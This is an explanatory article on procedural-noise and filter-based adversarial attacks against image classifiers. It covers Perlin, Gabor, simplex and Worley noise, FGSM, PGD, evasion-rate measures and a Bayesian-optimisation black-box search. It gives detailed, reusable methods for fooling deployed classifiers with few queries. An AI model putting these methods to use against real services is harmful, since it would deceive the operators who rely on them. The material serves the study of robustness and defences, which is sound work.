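# Procedural noise and image filters in adversarial attacks and defences for image classifiers

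## Adversarial examples and how attacks on image classifiers are measured

Procedural noise is a texture that a computer calculates from a short formula with a few adjustable numbers. Film and graphics studios use it for clouds, marble and other natural-looking surfaces. Adding it faintly to a photograph can make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give the wrong name. Noise that an attacker gets by running an image filter over the photograph can do this too. Researchers have studied both as attacks. Some have also tried to defend classifiers by adding the noise to training pictures or filtering pictures before classification.

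### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. From these numbers it computes a probability for every class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest probability is its top label. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a tabby cat. For the original photograph, the classifier computed a probability of 0.706 for "tabby" and 0.221 for "tiger cat". After a procedural pattern was added, people could still see a cat, but the classifier's top label was "shower curtain" at 0.236, and "tabby" had dropped to 0.157.

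An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still label it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such inputs by searching for the barely visible change that most increased a network's error. The term's meaning has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it by a natural-looking input, a small, deliberate change, and a wrong output.

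Asking people to relabel thousands of altered pictures would be slow, so researchers limit the alteration and assume that the correct label still applies. This limit, called the perturbation budget or ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 16, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because Co and colleagues clip values to the valid range. Sixteen steps are only about 6% of the scale, but every value may change at once, and a colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values.

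Papers state budgets in different ways. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.0155, 0.031 and 0.0465 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 4, 8 and 12 out of 255. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) sets no cap per pixel and reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a figure in decibels that falls as the average squared change grows. Most of its experiments use a PSNR of 20, or a root-mean-square change of 25.5 out of 255 per value. Changing every value by 16, the most that ε = 16 permits, gives a PSNR of about 24, so an attack at 20 decibels makes a larger root-mean-square change.

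Perturbations with the same ε can differ in visibility. Co and colleagues note that broad, slowly varying patterns are easier to see than fine ones under the same cap.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs, and each submission counts as one query. Some black-box attacks need the full list of probabilities, from which the attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came close, while others need only the top label.

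Queries cost money on a paid service, and sending many of them may arouse suspicion. Co and colleagues report that earlier black-box attacks took tens to hundreds of thousands of queries on realistic photographs, and that the one they knew of that used the fewest averaged about 1,000 per image.

An attacker can save queries if a perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools a model it wasn't designed for. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that a perturbation computed for one network could make another network, trained on different data, misclassify the same image. The attacker can therefore build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting image to the real target.

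A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on a large share of the images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern did not change an image's label, they added the smallest extra perturbation that would, then shrank the result to fit the budget. With a budget of 10, the finished patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. A pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the five other networks they tested.

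Their method needs white-box access. Co and colleagues noticed that universal perturbations look rather like procedural textures, and conjectured that a texture generated directly from a formula might work as a universal perturbation, without access to the model.

### Following the gradient: FGSM and PGD

The usual white-box attacks rely on the model's loss, a number J that grows as the answer for an image x gets further from the true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would increase J. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made a one-line attack out of this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

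x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so almost every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down. FGSM is fast because it computes the gradient only once. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it is not designed to find the smallest change that would fool the classifier.

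Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and moving any value that exceeds the budget back to its limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They concluded that an attacker using only gradients would be unlikely to do much better. This is a conjecture based on experiments, and they acknowledge that isolated perturbations with higher losses could exist. PGD is still the standard test of a defence, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

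Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because their effects add up. In a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same strength shifts the sum much less because the increases and decreases it causes largely cancel.

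### Adversarial training and noise training

In noise training, researchers add random noise to the training images and keep the labels. The noise does not depend on the model. In adversarial training, they attack the model during training, typically with FGSM or PGD, and train it on the resulting images, so the perturbations change as the weights change. One variant uses perturbations made against other models.

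Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss on a given image. The outer minimization trains the model to reduce that loss. Noise training replaces the inner maximization with a randomly drawn perturbation, which lowers the loss for typical perturbations but may not lower it for the worst one.

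Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, using a large budget of ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An untreated network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training on random noise made almost no difference, with an error of 86.2% when each pixel moved by exactly +ε or −ε and 90.4% when the noise could take any value in between.

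The test slightly favours adversarial training because both used the same attack. It also covers only noise in which each pixel varies independently of its neighbours. In a procedural cloud texture, neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, so the MNIST result doesn't show whether training on procedural noise helps.

### The image sets

Three collections of labelled pictures supply most of the evidence:

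- ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which the networks in these experiments take at 224×224 or 299×299 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has equally many pictures of the same size, spread over 100 classes.

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images differ in size, which matters for textures. Yan and colleagues spaced the grid underlying one of their patterns at 40 pixels on ImageNet, which is wider than a whole CIFAR-10 image, and at 4 pixels on CIFAR-10.

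### Counting the errors

Co and colleagues define a pattern's universal evasion rate as the share of images that the model misclassifies when the same pattern is added to all of them. This includes images that the model also misclassifies without the pattern. Yan and colleagues use the same measure and call the share of images still classified correctly "robust accuracy".

For the input-specific evasion rate, the attacker may try a collection of patterns on each image, and the image counts if at least one of them causes an error. This rate again includes images the model already misclassified without any pattern. Co and colleagues use "success rate" for the same measure calculated only on images the model originally classified correctly. Other papers report the loss of accuracy, either in percentage points or as a share of the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images).

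Suppose a classifier gets 80 out of 100 pictures right, and an attacker has two patterns, A and B. With A added to every picture, the classifier makes 50 errors, the original 20 plus 30 new ones. With B instead, it makes 44 errors, the original 20 plus 24 new ones, and 18 of those 24 are on pictures it still got right with A.

| Measure | How to count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Universal evasion rate of A | 20 old errors and 30 new ones, out of 100 | 50% |
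| Input-specific evasion rate of A and B | 20 old errors, 30 new ones from A and 18 more from B, out of 100 | 68% |
| Success rate of A and B | 30 + 18 new errors, out of the 80 pictures that were right | 60% |
| Loss of accuracy under A | from 80% down to 50% | 30 points, or 37.5% of the clean accuracy |

The classifier and the patterns are the same in these rows. An author could accurately quote 68% to make the attack look strong, or 30 points to make it look weak.

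Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the share of images whose predicted label changes, regardless of the true label. If A also moves 12 of the 20 old errors from one wrong label to another, its fooling ratio is 42%. Warnecke and Rieck call this measure the success rate, but Co and colleagues use that name for a different measure, so their figures are not comparable.

Universal and input-specific evasion rates can differ widely. In tests by Co and colleagues, the Inception v3 network misclassified 22.3% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Random noise with ε = 16 had a median universal evasion rate of 27.0%, so the median pattern lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. The input-specific rate of the same noise was 46.8%, because it counted every picture that was misclassified under at least one of the 10,000 random patterns tried. Adding patterns can raise this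 rate but never lower it, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used. It also assumes that the attacker can find out which pattern works on each picture, which requires querying the network.

Comparing models also requires knowing their error rates on unaltered images. VGG-19 misclassified 29.4% of these images and Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 20.1%. A universal evasion rate of 50% would therefore mean an accuracy loss of about 21 percentage points for VGG-19 and about 30 for Inception ResNet v2.

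Common corruptions are disturbances such as noise, blur and bad weather that degrade images without an attacker. Research on them averages accuracy over a set of disturbances and does not search for the worst one. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists Perlin noise, the best-known procedural texture, among the disturbances in one ImageNet benchmark. A classifier can score well on average on such a benchmark even if attacks using Perlin noise have a high input-specific evasion rate against it.

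### Where the noise comes from

An attacker can generate noise with a graphics formula, an existing image filter, or a filter fitted to the model. The formula requires neither the image nor the model, and the same pattern can be used on every image. Co and colleagues used Perlin and Gabor noise in this way, and Yan and colleagues added simplex and Worley noise. An existing filter, such as a blur, requires the image. The attacker uses the difference between the image and its filtered copy, called a noise residual, as the perturbation. Agarwal and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2020. Warnecke and Rieck instead optimise the weights of a small filter to increase the model's loss. Fitting the filter requires white-box access and some sample images, but the fitted filter then needs only one pass over each new image. Of the three methods, only the formula gives a universal perturbation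 in the strict sense, because a filter produces different noise for each image even though the procedure stays fixed.

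## Generating a procedural noise pattern

According to *A Survey of Procedural Noise Functions*, by Lagae, Lefebvre and colleagues, the code for a procedural texture typically takes up a few kilobytes, while stored noise images take up megabytes. The code can compute any pixel without computing the others, and changing a few parameters produces a different pattern of the same general kind.

Perlin noise and simplex noise start from random choices at points on a regular grid. Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small striped patch at random positions. Co and colleagues chose Perlin and Gabor noise to represent the two approaches. They left out noise that a program generates in advance and stores, because it needs too much memory for an attack meant to use few computing resources.

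### Perlin noise

Ken Perlin first used his noise function in 1983. In *Implementing Improved Perlin Noise*, he compares the effect he wanted to blurred random noise, with hills and valleys of roughly the same size and no preferred direction. Neighbouring pixels look alike because they depend on the same few random choices.

The program lays a square lattice over the picture and assigns each lattice point a gradient, which is an arrow of length 1 in a pseudo-random direction, meaning one that looks random but comes out the same every time. Co and colleagues use a shuffled list of whole numbers, Q, to pick each arrow from a list, V. The arrow for lattice point (i, j) is V[Q[Q[i] + j]]. Gustavson (2005), in *Simplex noise demystified*, recommends 8 or 16 arrows spread around the circle. He writes that the exact choice matters little as long as there are enough arrows and they cover all directions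 fairly evenly.

Each arrow describes a slope. The noise is zero at the lattice point, rises in the direction of the arrow and falls in the opposite direction. For a pixel inside a lattice square, the program extends the slope from each of the four corners in a straight line and calculates its height at the pixel. If the arrow is (a, b) and the pixel is offset by (p, q) from the corner, the height is the dot product a·p + b·q.

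The four heights usually differ, so the program blends them, with more weight for nearer corners. If the weights changed at a constant rate across the square, the pattern would have creases along the lattice lines. A fade curve prevents this:

s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³

Here t is the pixel's position across the square, from 0 at one side to 1 at the other. The curve also runs from 0 to 1 but is flat at both ends. Perlin originally used 3t² − 2t³, which is flat at the ends too, but its second derivative jumps at the border between squares. This left grid-like marks on surfaces when he used the noise to simulate bumps, so he switched to the fifth-degree curve.

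### One pixel worked through

Suppose the lattice points are 40 pixels apart and the pixel is in column 10, row 20. Dividing by 40 puts it at (0.25, 0.5) in lattice units. With the arrows below, the dot products are:

| Corner | Arrow | Offset from corner to pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.75, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0.25, −0.5) | 0.50 |
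| (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.75, −0.5) | 0.75 |

The pixel is a quarter of the way across the square, and s(0.25) ≈ 0.1035. The first two corners therefore blend to

0.8965 × 0.25 + 0.1035 × 0.50 ≈ 0.276

and the other two to

0.8965 × 0.50 + 0.1035 × 0.75 ≈ 0.526.

In the other direction the pixel is halfway, and s(0.5) = 0.5, so the noise value is the average of the two results, about 0.401. Without the fade curve it would be 0.4375, because the farther corners would count for more.

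### Adding octaves and bands

One layer of Perlin noise has features of only one size. To add detail, Co and colleagues sum several layers, called octaves, each with half the lattice spacing of the one before:

S(x, y) = sum over n = 1 to Ω of p(2ⁿ⁻¹·x/λx, 2ⁿ⁻¹·y/λy)

In this formula, p is the single-layer noise, λx and λy are the horizontal and vertical lattice spacings in pixels, and Ω is the number of octaves. Perlin's turbulence function, which he uses for crinkled surfaces and marble, divides each layer by its frequency so that fine detail stays faint. Co and colleagues' formula omits this division, so the finest layer has as much weight as the broadest.

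They then pass the sum through a sine function, which they call a sine colour map:

G(x, y) = sin(2π·φ·S(x, y))

Perlin also uses a sine to make the stripes in marble. If S is the height of a landscape, the sine produces bands like the contour lines on a map. It completes one cycle from light to dark and back for every change of 1/φ in height, so the bands are closer together on steep slopes than on gentle ones. Co and colleagues added the sine to create more edges, since plain Perlin noise changes too gradually to have many.

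For the example pixel, with one octave and φ = 4, the result is sin(2π × 4 × 0.401) ≈ −0.61. A second octave would sample the noise at (0.5, 1), where the same arrows give 0.25. The sum would rise to 0.651, but the sine would still be −0.61, because a rise of 0.25 is one full cycle when φ = 4. Most of the surrounding pixels would change, however.

### Fitting the pattern to the budget

The sine gives values between −1 and 1, which would be invisible on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying by the perturbation budget, here ε = 16, turns −0.61 into about −9.7. Adding this to a pixel value of 100 gives 90 after rounding.

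Co and colleagues clip the pattern to the range from −ε to ε before they add it to the image and clip the result. This changes nothing if the multiplier is ε, as in the example. A multiplier of 32 would flatten the peaks of the sine, leaving two thirds of each cycle at exactly +16 or −16. The pattern would stay within the same budget but change the image more, with harder edges between its bands.

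### Gabor noise

Gabor noise is made of small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges. One such patch is a Gabor kernel, which Co and colleagues define as

g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x·cos ω + y·sin ω)]

The cosine makes the stripes. Their wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next, and the angle ω is the direction in which brightness changes. When λ = 8 and ω = 0, the stripes are vertical, with bright lines at x = 0 and x = 8 and a dark line at x = 4. The exponential, a bell-shaped Gaussian, makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre.

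The program scatters random points over the picture, centres a copy of the kernel on each and adds up the copies wherever they overlap. In the general form of Gabor noise, every copy can have its own weight, width, wavelength and direction, which makes the noise very versatile but gives it a huge number of parameters. Co and colleagues use the same settings for all points. Their full formula is

S(x, y) = (1/ξ) · sum over n = 1 to ξ, and over all points i, of g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ; σ, λ, ω + nπ/ξ)

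where (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the random points and ξ controls isotropy, meaning how evenly the stripes cover all directions. With ξ = 1 they all run the same way. With ξ = 2 a second set crosses the first at right angles, and with ξ = 12 there is a set every 15 degrees.

Overlapping kernels reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, which leaves patches of low contrast. Co and colleagues even these out with an algorithm by Fabrice Neyret and Eric Heitz, so that the pattern swings between its extremes everywhere. When they swapped the finishing steps of the two noises, the sine map hid the stripes of the Gabor kernels, and the contrast algorithm turned Perlin noise into flat images with few edges.

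Co and colleagues call σ the width of the Gaussian, but in their formula a larger σ makes the Gaussian narrower. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, use the same exponential with σ between 1.5 and 9. In that formula, even σ = 1.5 would reduce the kernel to less than a thousandth of its height one pixel from the centre, leaving dots and no stripes. The σ in the experiments is therefore presumably a true width, with larger values giving larger patches. Their formula also multiplies by λ, whereas the first formula divides by it. This would make λ a frequency, but they describe it as the thickness of the bands.

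### Simplex noise

Perlin designed simplex noise in 2001 to replace his original function. It looks much like Perlin noise, but *Efficient computational noise in GLSL* (McEwan, 2012) lists the absence of artifacts along the horizontal and vertical axes among its advantages. Yan and colleagues tried simplex noise partly because they suspected that such artifacts might also make Perlin noise a weaker attack.

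In two dimensions, simplex noise uses a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each pixel depends on three corners instead of four. To find the right triangle, the program first skews the coordinates (u, v) so that pairs of triangles become squares:

u′ = u + F·(u + v), v′ = v + F·(u + v), with F = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366

Rounding u′ and v′ down identifies the square. Comparing the pixel's two offsets from the corner of that square then shows which of the two triangles it is in. The program reverses the skew to get true distances, and each corner contributes

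max(0, r² − d²)⁴ · (gradient · offset)

where d is the distance from the corner to the pixel and r² is usually 0.5 or 0.6. The noise value is the sum of the three contributions, so there is no step-by-step blending along each axis. With r² = 0.5, a corner's influence fades to zero just as it reaches the opposite side of the triangle. The nearest corner dominates. At the point (0.25, 0.5) from the earlier example, its dot product gets about 13 and 18 times the weight of the other two.

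Yan and colleagues divide the pixel coordinates by a step S before this calculation, so the unit of the lattice is S pixels (40 in their ImageNet examples). They also generate simplex noise in three and four dimensions. Gustavson explains that the advantage of a simplex lattice over a square one grows with each dimension, because a point in N dimensions has N + 1 corners around it instead of 2ᴺ. In four dimensions, that is 5 corners instead of 16.

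### Worley noise

Worley noise has no gradients. The program picks N random points in the picture, and the value of each pixel depends on its distance to the nearest of them. For a pixel at (x, y) and a point at (a, b), the distance is

d = √((x − a)² + (y − b)²)

If the pixel is at (10, 20) and the two closest points are at (13, 24) and (30, 20), the distances are 5 and 20, and only the smaller one is used. Yan and colleagues normalise the distances and write the same value into each pixel's red, green and blue channels, which gives a grey pattern. They then colour the random points red.

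The picture is divided into cells, one for each point. The value is lowest at the point and grows towards the edges of the cell, where a neighbouring point becomes equally close. The slope changes abruptly at these edges, which form a net of straight ridges that looks like cracked mud. Yan and colleagues show examples with 50 and 100 points. In a picture of 224×224 pixels, the average cell then has about the area of a square with sides of 32 or 22 pixels, respectively.

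### What the parameters change

| Noise | Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Perlin | λx, λy | Stretches the pattern horizontally or vertically; unequal values produce streaks |
| Perlin | Ω | Adds finer detail and more bends |
| Perlin | φ | Makes the bands thinner and more numerous |
| Gabor | σ (as a true width) | Makes each patch of stripes larger |
| Gabor | λ | Makes the stripes wider and fewer |
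| Gabor | ω | Rotates the stripes |
| Gabor | ξ | Mixes in more directions, until none stands out |
| Simplex | S | Makes the light and dark areas broader |
| Worley | N | Makes the cells smaller |

Co and colleagues let λx, λy, φ, σ and λ range up to the side length of the image in pixels. They limit Ω to 4 and ξ to 12 because higher values barely change the picture. The attacker can also reshuffle the list that determines the Perlin gradients, or scatter the Gabor points again. This moves the bands and stripes without changing their general appearance.

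The settings affect both how a pattern looks and how many errors it causes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness* that low image resolution spoils the texture the sine map is supposed to create.

### Searching four numbers instead of 150,528

An attacker choosing a perturbation freely has to set 150,528 values for a 224×224 colour image. Even if each value could only be +16 or −16, the number of possible perturbations would have more than 45,000 digits. For Perlin noise, ten settings each for λx, λy and φ, combined with the four possible values of Ω, give 4,000 patterns, few enough for a computer to generate them all.

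The small number of parameters also makes it practical for a black-box attack to use the results of earlier queries to pick the next settings to try. Co and colleagues point out that such guided search methods can work efficiently with four parameters but scale badly to the hundreds of thousands of values in an image.

All this helps only if harmful patterns are common among those the formula can produce, since the attacker can't reach any others. FGSM, for example, can raise one pixel value and lower the one beside it, but one octave of Perlin noise on a 40-pixel lattice, with a small φ, changes too smoothly to do that. The formula also doesn't depend on what is in the photograph. If only perturbations outside its range would fool the classifier on a particular image, no number of queries will find one.

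Co and colleagues suggest widening the range of patterns by adding parameters, such as the choice of colour map. This would enlarge the search, and they warn that untuned patterns might then cause errors on fewer images.

### Generation time

Tang and colleagues measured how long it takes to generate a random Perlin pattern and how long it takes to compute one FGSM example:

| Computation | Processor | Mean time |
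|---|---|---|
| Perlin pattern | CPU | 52.3 ms |
| FGSM example | GPU | 115 ms |
| FGSM example | CPU | 284 ms |

Generating the Perlin pattern took less than half as long as FGSM, even though only FGSM ran on a graphics processor. When both used the same kind of processor, generating the Perlin pattern was more than five times as fast. Tang and colleagues chose FGSM for the comparison because even accelerated forms of adversarial training must compute it at least once. They also note that CPUs can generate Perlin patterns in parallel, so training on the noise need not take longer than ordinary training.

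The ratio will differ for other classifiers. FGSM runs the image forwards and backwards through the network to compute the gradient, so it is slower on larger networks, whereas the time to generate a Perlin pattern depends on the image size and the number of octaves. The gap is even wider for a universal attack, because one pattern is used for all images, while FGSM needs a new gradient for each.

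## Attacking a classifier with procedural noise

Co and colleagues first tested procedural noise with randomly chosen parameters. They generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns and added each one to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 16. They compared these with 10,000 patterns of random noise that changed every pixel value by exactly +16 or −16. No noise within the ε limit can change the image more, so if a procedural pattern causes many more errors, its structure must be the reason.

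### Random patterns

These are the universal evasion rates on Inception v3, in per cent:

| Pattern | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| Lower quartile | 26.8 | 39.9 | 47.2 |
| Median | 27.0 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| Upper quartile | 27.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 |
| Strongest | 27.9 | 61.8 | 73.2 |

Random patterns differed little in how many errors they caused. Perlin patterns varied a great deal, but three quarters of them caused errors on at least 47.2% of the images, far more than the strongest random pattern did.

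The rates include the 22.3% of images that Inception v3 misclassified without any noise. For the median Perlin pattern, the new errors therefore come to

57.7 − 22.3 = 35.4 percentage points,

and as a share of the images that the network originally classified correctly,

35.4 ÷ (100 − 22.3) ≈ 0.46.

So the median pattern turned at least about 46% of the correct answers into errors. The true share may be higher because noise sometimes corrects an old error, which offsets a new one in the total. The same calculation gives 34% for the median Gabor pattern, 6% for random noise and 66% for the strongest Perlin pattern.

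Strong patterns also transfer between networks. One Perlin pattern had a universal evasion rate of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50, 73.2% on Inception v3 and 58.2% on Inception ResNet v2. The evasion rates of the same patterns on different models had correlations of at least 0.80. An attacker could therefore test patterns on a freely available network and use the best one on the target without querying it first. However, all these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show how well the patterns transfer to a model with different training data.

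### Trying many patterns on each image

Trying all 1,000 patterns on each image requires only the top label. The input-specific evasion rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Perlin | Gabor | Random noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 55.7 | 25.9 |
| Inception v3 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 46.8 | 22.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
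| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 79.4 | 72.7 | 37.5 | 20.1 |

The comparison favours random noise, which had 10,000 attempts per image instead of 1,000. It still caused far fewer errors.

The network in the last row had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which also uses gradient-based perturbations made against other networks. This lowered the Perlin rate by less than eight points. For at least 74% of the images this network had classified correctly, at least one of 1,000 random Perlin patterns still worked. The training helped more against single patterns. The Perlin pattern that reached 58.2% on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 reached 45.9% on the adversarially trained version. Co and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks don't represent the whole space of adversarial examples, so training on them leaves networks vulnerable to other kinds.

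Some ImageNet errors are trivial, such as labelling a tabby a "tiger cat". Co and colleagues therefore also counted how often the true label dropped out of the model's five most probable labels. At least one Perlin pattern pushed it out of the top five on 92.6% of images for VGG-19, 79.5% for Inception v3 and 53.6% for the adversarially trained network. Without noise, the top-five error rates were below 10%.

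### Sensitive and insensitive images

Most images are either easy or hard to attack with this noise. For each model, Co and colleagues found one large group of images that the model misclassified under almost every pattern and another that almost no pattern affected. Part of this split comes from the way they counted errors, because an image that the model misclassifies even without noise will usually count as an error under nearly every pattern and so fall into the first group.

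*Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* avoids this problem. In that study, Co and colleagues measured the fooling ratio, the share of predictions that the noise changed. They used a smaller budget, ε = 12, and 1,000 Gabor patterns whose stripes all ran in one direction. The median pattern changed these shares of predictions:

| Model | Gabor | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |
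| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |

The split between sensitive and insensitive images remained. For a quarter of the images on VGG-19, at most 18.4% of the Gabor patterns changed the label, while for another quarter at least 90% did. On Inception v3, at most 0.3% of the patterns changed the label for the least sensitive quarter.

ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. A buyer or developer therefore can't use a random-noise test to determine which of two models will be less sensitive to procedural noise.

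If an image resists Perlin noise, switching to Gabor noise may not help an attacker much. In the larger experiment, images' sensitivities to the two types had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92, although images that the models misclassified anyway raise this figure.

### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues tested their two types of noise on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a budget of about 12 out of 255. They fixed the settings in advance and didn't query the models. The universal evasion rates, in per cent, were:

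| Model | Simplex, 2D | Simplex, 4D | Worley, 50 points | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Inception v3 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| NAS | 35.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 41.8 |

NAS is a network whose architecture came from an automated search. Worley noise did better than simplex noise on all four models. On Inception v3, Worley noise with 100 points also caused more errors than the median Perlin pattern of Co and colleagues did with a budget of 16.

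Yan and colleagues claim that their simplex and Worley noises outperform Perlin noise, but they tested Perlin patterns at only one lattice spacing and one sine frequency. Evasion rates for Perlin patterns on Inception v3 can range from 26% to 73% depending on the settings. Their test shows that simplex and Worley noise are effective, but ranking the types would require comparing many settings of each.

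They also attacked VGG-19 with perturbations that three gradient-based methods had produced for Inception v3. PGD reached an evasion rate of 29.2%, and the best of the three reached 40.0%. VGG-19 misclassified 29.4% of the unaltered images in the tests by Co and colleagues, so the PGD perturbations probably didn't transfer at all. Procedural noise doesn't have this problem because it isn't fitted to any network.

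The comparison with other universal perturbations was closer. At a budget of about 10, Worley noise reached 56.0% on VGG-19 and simplex noise 55.2%. The best competitor, GD-UAP, which needs a network but no images, reached 54.3%. The universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 39.9%, but Yan and colleagues used one computed for Inception v1, not for VGG-19. Matching GD-UAP is notable because the noise patterns need neither a network nor images.

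### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

Random draws make no use of earlier results. Bayesian optimisation is a guided search that does. To attack one photograph, Co and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They try a few settings of the four noise parameters and record the probability that the classifier computes for the true label.
2. They fit a Gaussian process to these results. This is a statistical model that gives, for every untried setting, a predicted probability μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where the prediction is less certain.
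3. They calculate for the untried settings how much each can be expected to improve on the lowest probability so far.
4. They query the classifier with the most promising setting, add the result to the data and return to step 2. The search ends when the top label is wrong or the queries run out.

The Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar settings have similar effects. Co and colleagues express this with a function called the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

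k(r) = (1 + √5·r/l + 5r²/(3l²)) · exp(−√5·r/l)

Here r is the distance between two settings and l is a length scale. The correlation is 1 for identical settings, about 0.52 at a distance of l, and about 0.14 at 2l. A result therefore affects predictions for nearby settings but has little influence on those for distant ones.

For step 3 they use a formula called expected improvement:

EI = σ · (γ·Φ(γ) + N(γ)), with γ = (best − μ)/σ

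N is the standard normal bell curve, and Φ(γ) is the area under it to the left of γ. Suppose the lowest probability so far is 0.40. For setting A, the model predicts 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For setting B, it predicts 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected improvement is about 0.054 for A and 0.057 for B, so the next query tests B. B's predicted value is worse than the best result so far, but it is uncertain enough that the actual result could be much better. This keeps the search from staying around the first good setting it finds.

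The method needs the classifier's probabilities, because top labels alone would give the Gaussian process almost nothing to work with.

#### Searching for a universal pattern

To find one pattern that works on many images, Co and colleagues replaced the probability with the share of errors on a small training set, which they could measure from the classifier's top labels alone. The best Perlin pattern chosen with 50 training images caused errors on 71.4% of the 5,000 test images. Using 500 training images raised this only to 72.9%, so 50 were enough to find an effective pattern.

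The search contributed less to this result than the noise did. Among the random Perlin patterns, the top 2% had evasion rates above 70.2%. An attacker who draws 100 patterns at random has an 87% chance of getting at least one of these, and the Bayesian search also needed up to 100 evaluations. Each evaluation covers the entire training set, so 100 evaluations on 50 images require 5,000 queries to the classifier.

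#### Searching for each image

Search helps more when the attacker can choose a different pattern for each photograph. Co and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random draws and with L-BFGS, a standard method that follows an estimated slope downhill. They also ran the bandit attack of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which uses queries to estimate the gradient for the whole image. All attacks had the same budget, ε = 16, and the same target, Inception v3:

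| Attack | Query limit | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 100 | 19.8 | 71.7% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 70.1 | 86.5% |
| Perlin, random draws | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Bandits | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandits | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandits | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

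Bayesian optimisation needed about a fifth as many queries as random draws to reach the same success rate. L-BFGS often got stuck at settings that were better than their neighbours but not good enough, and then had to restart elsewhere.

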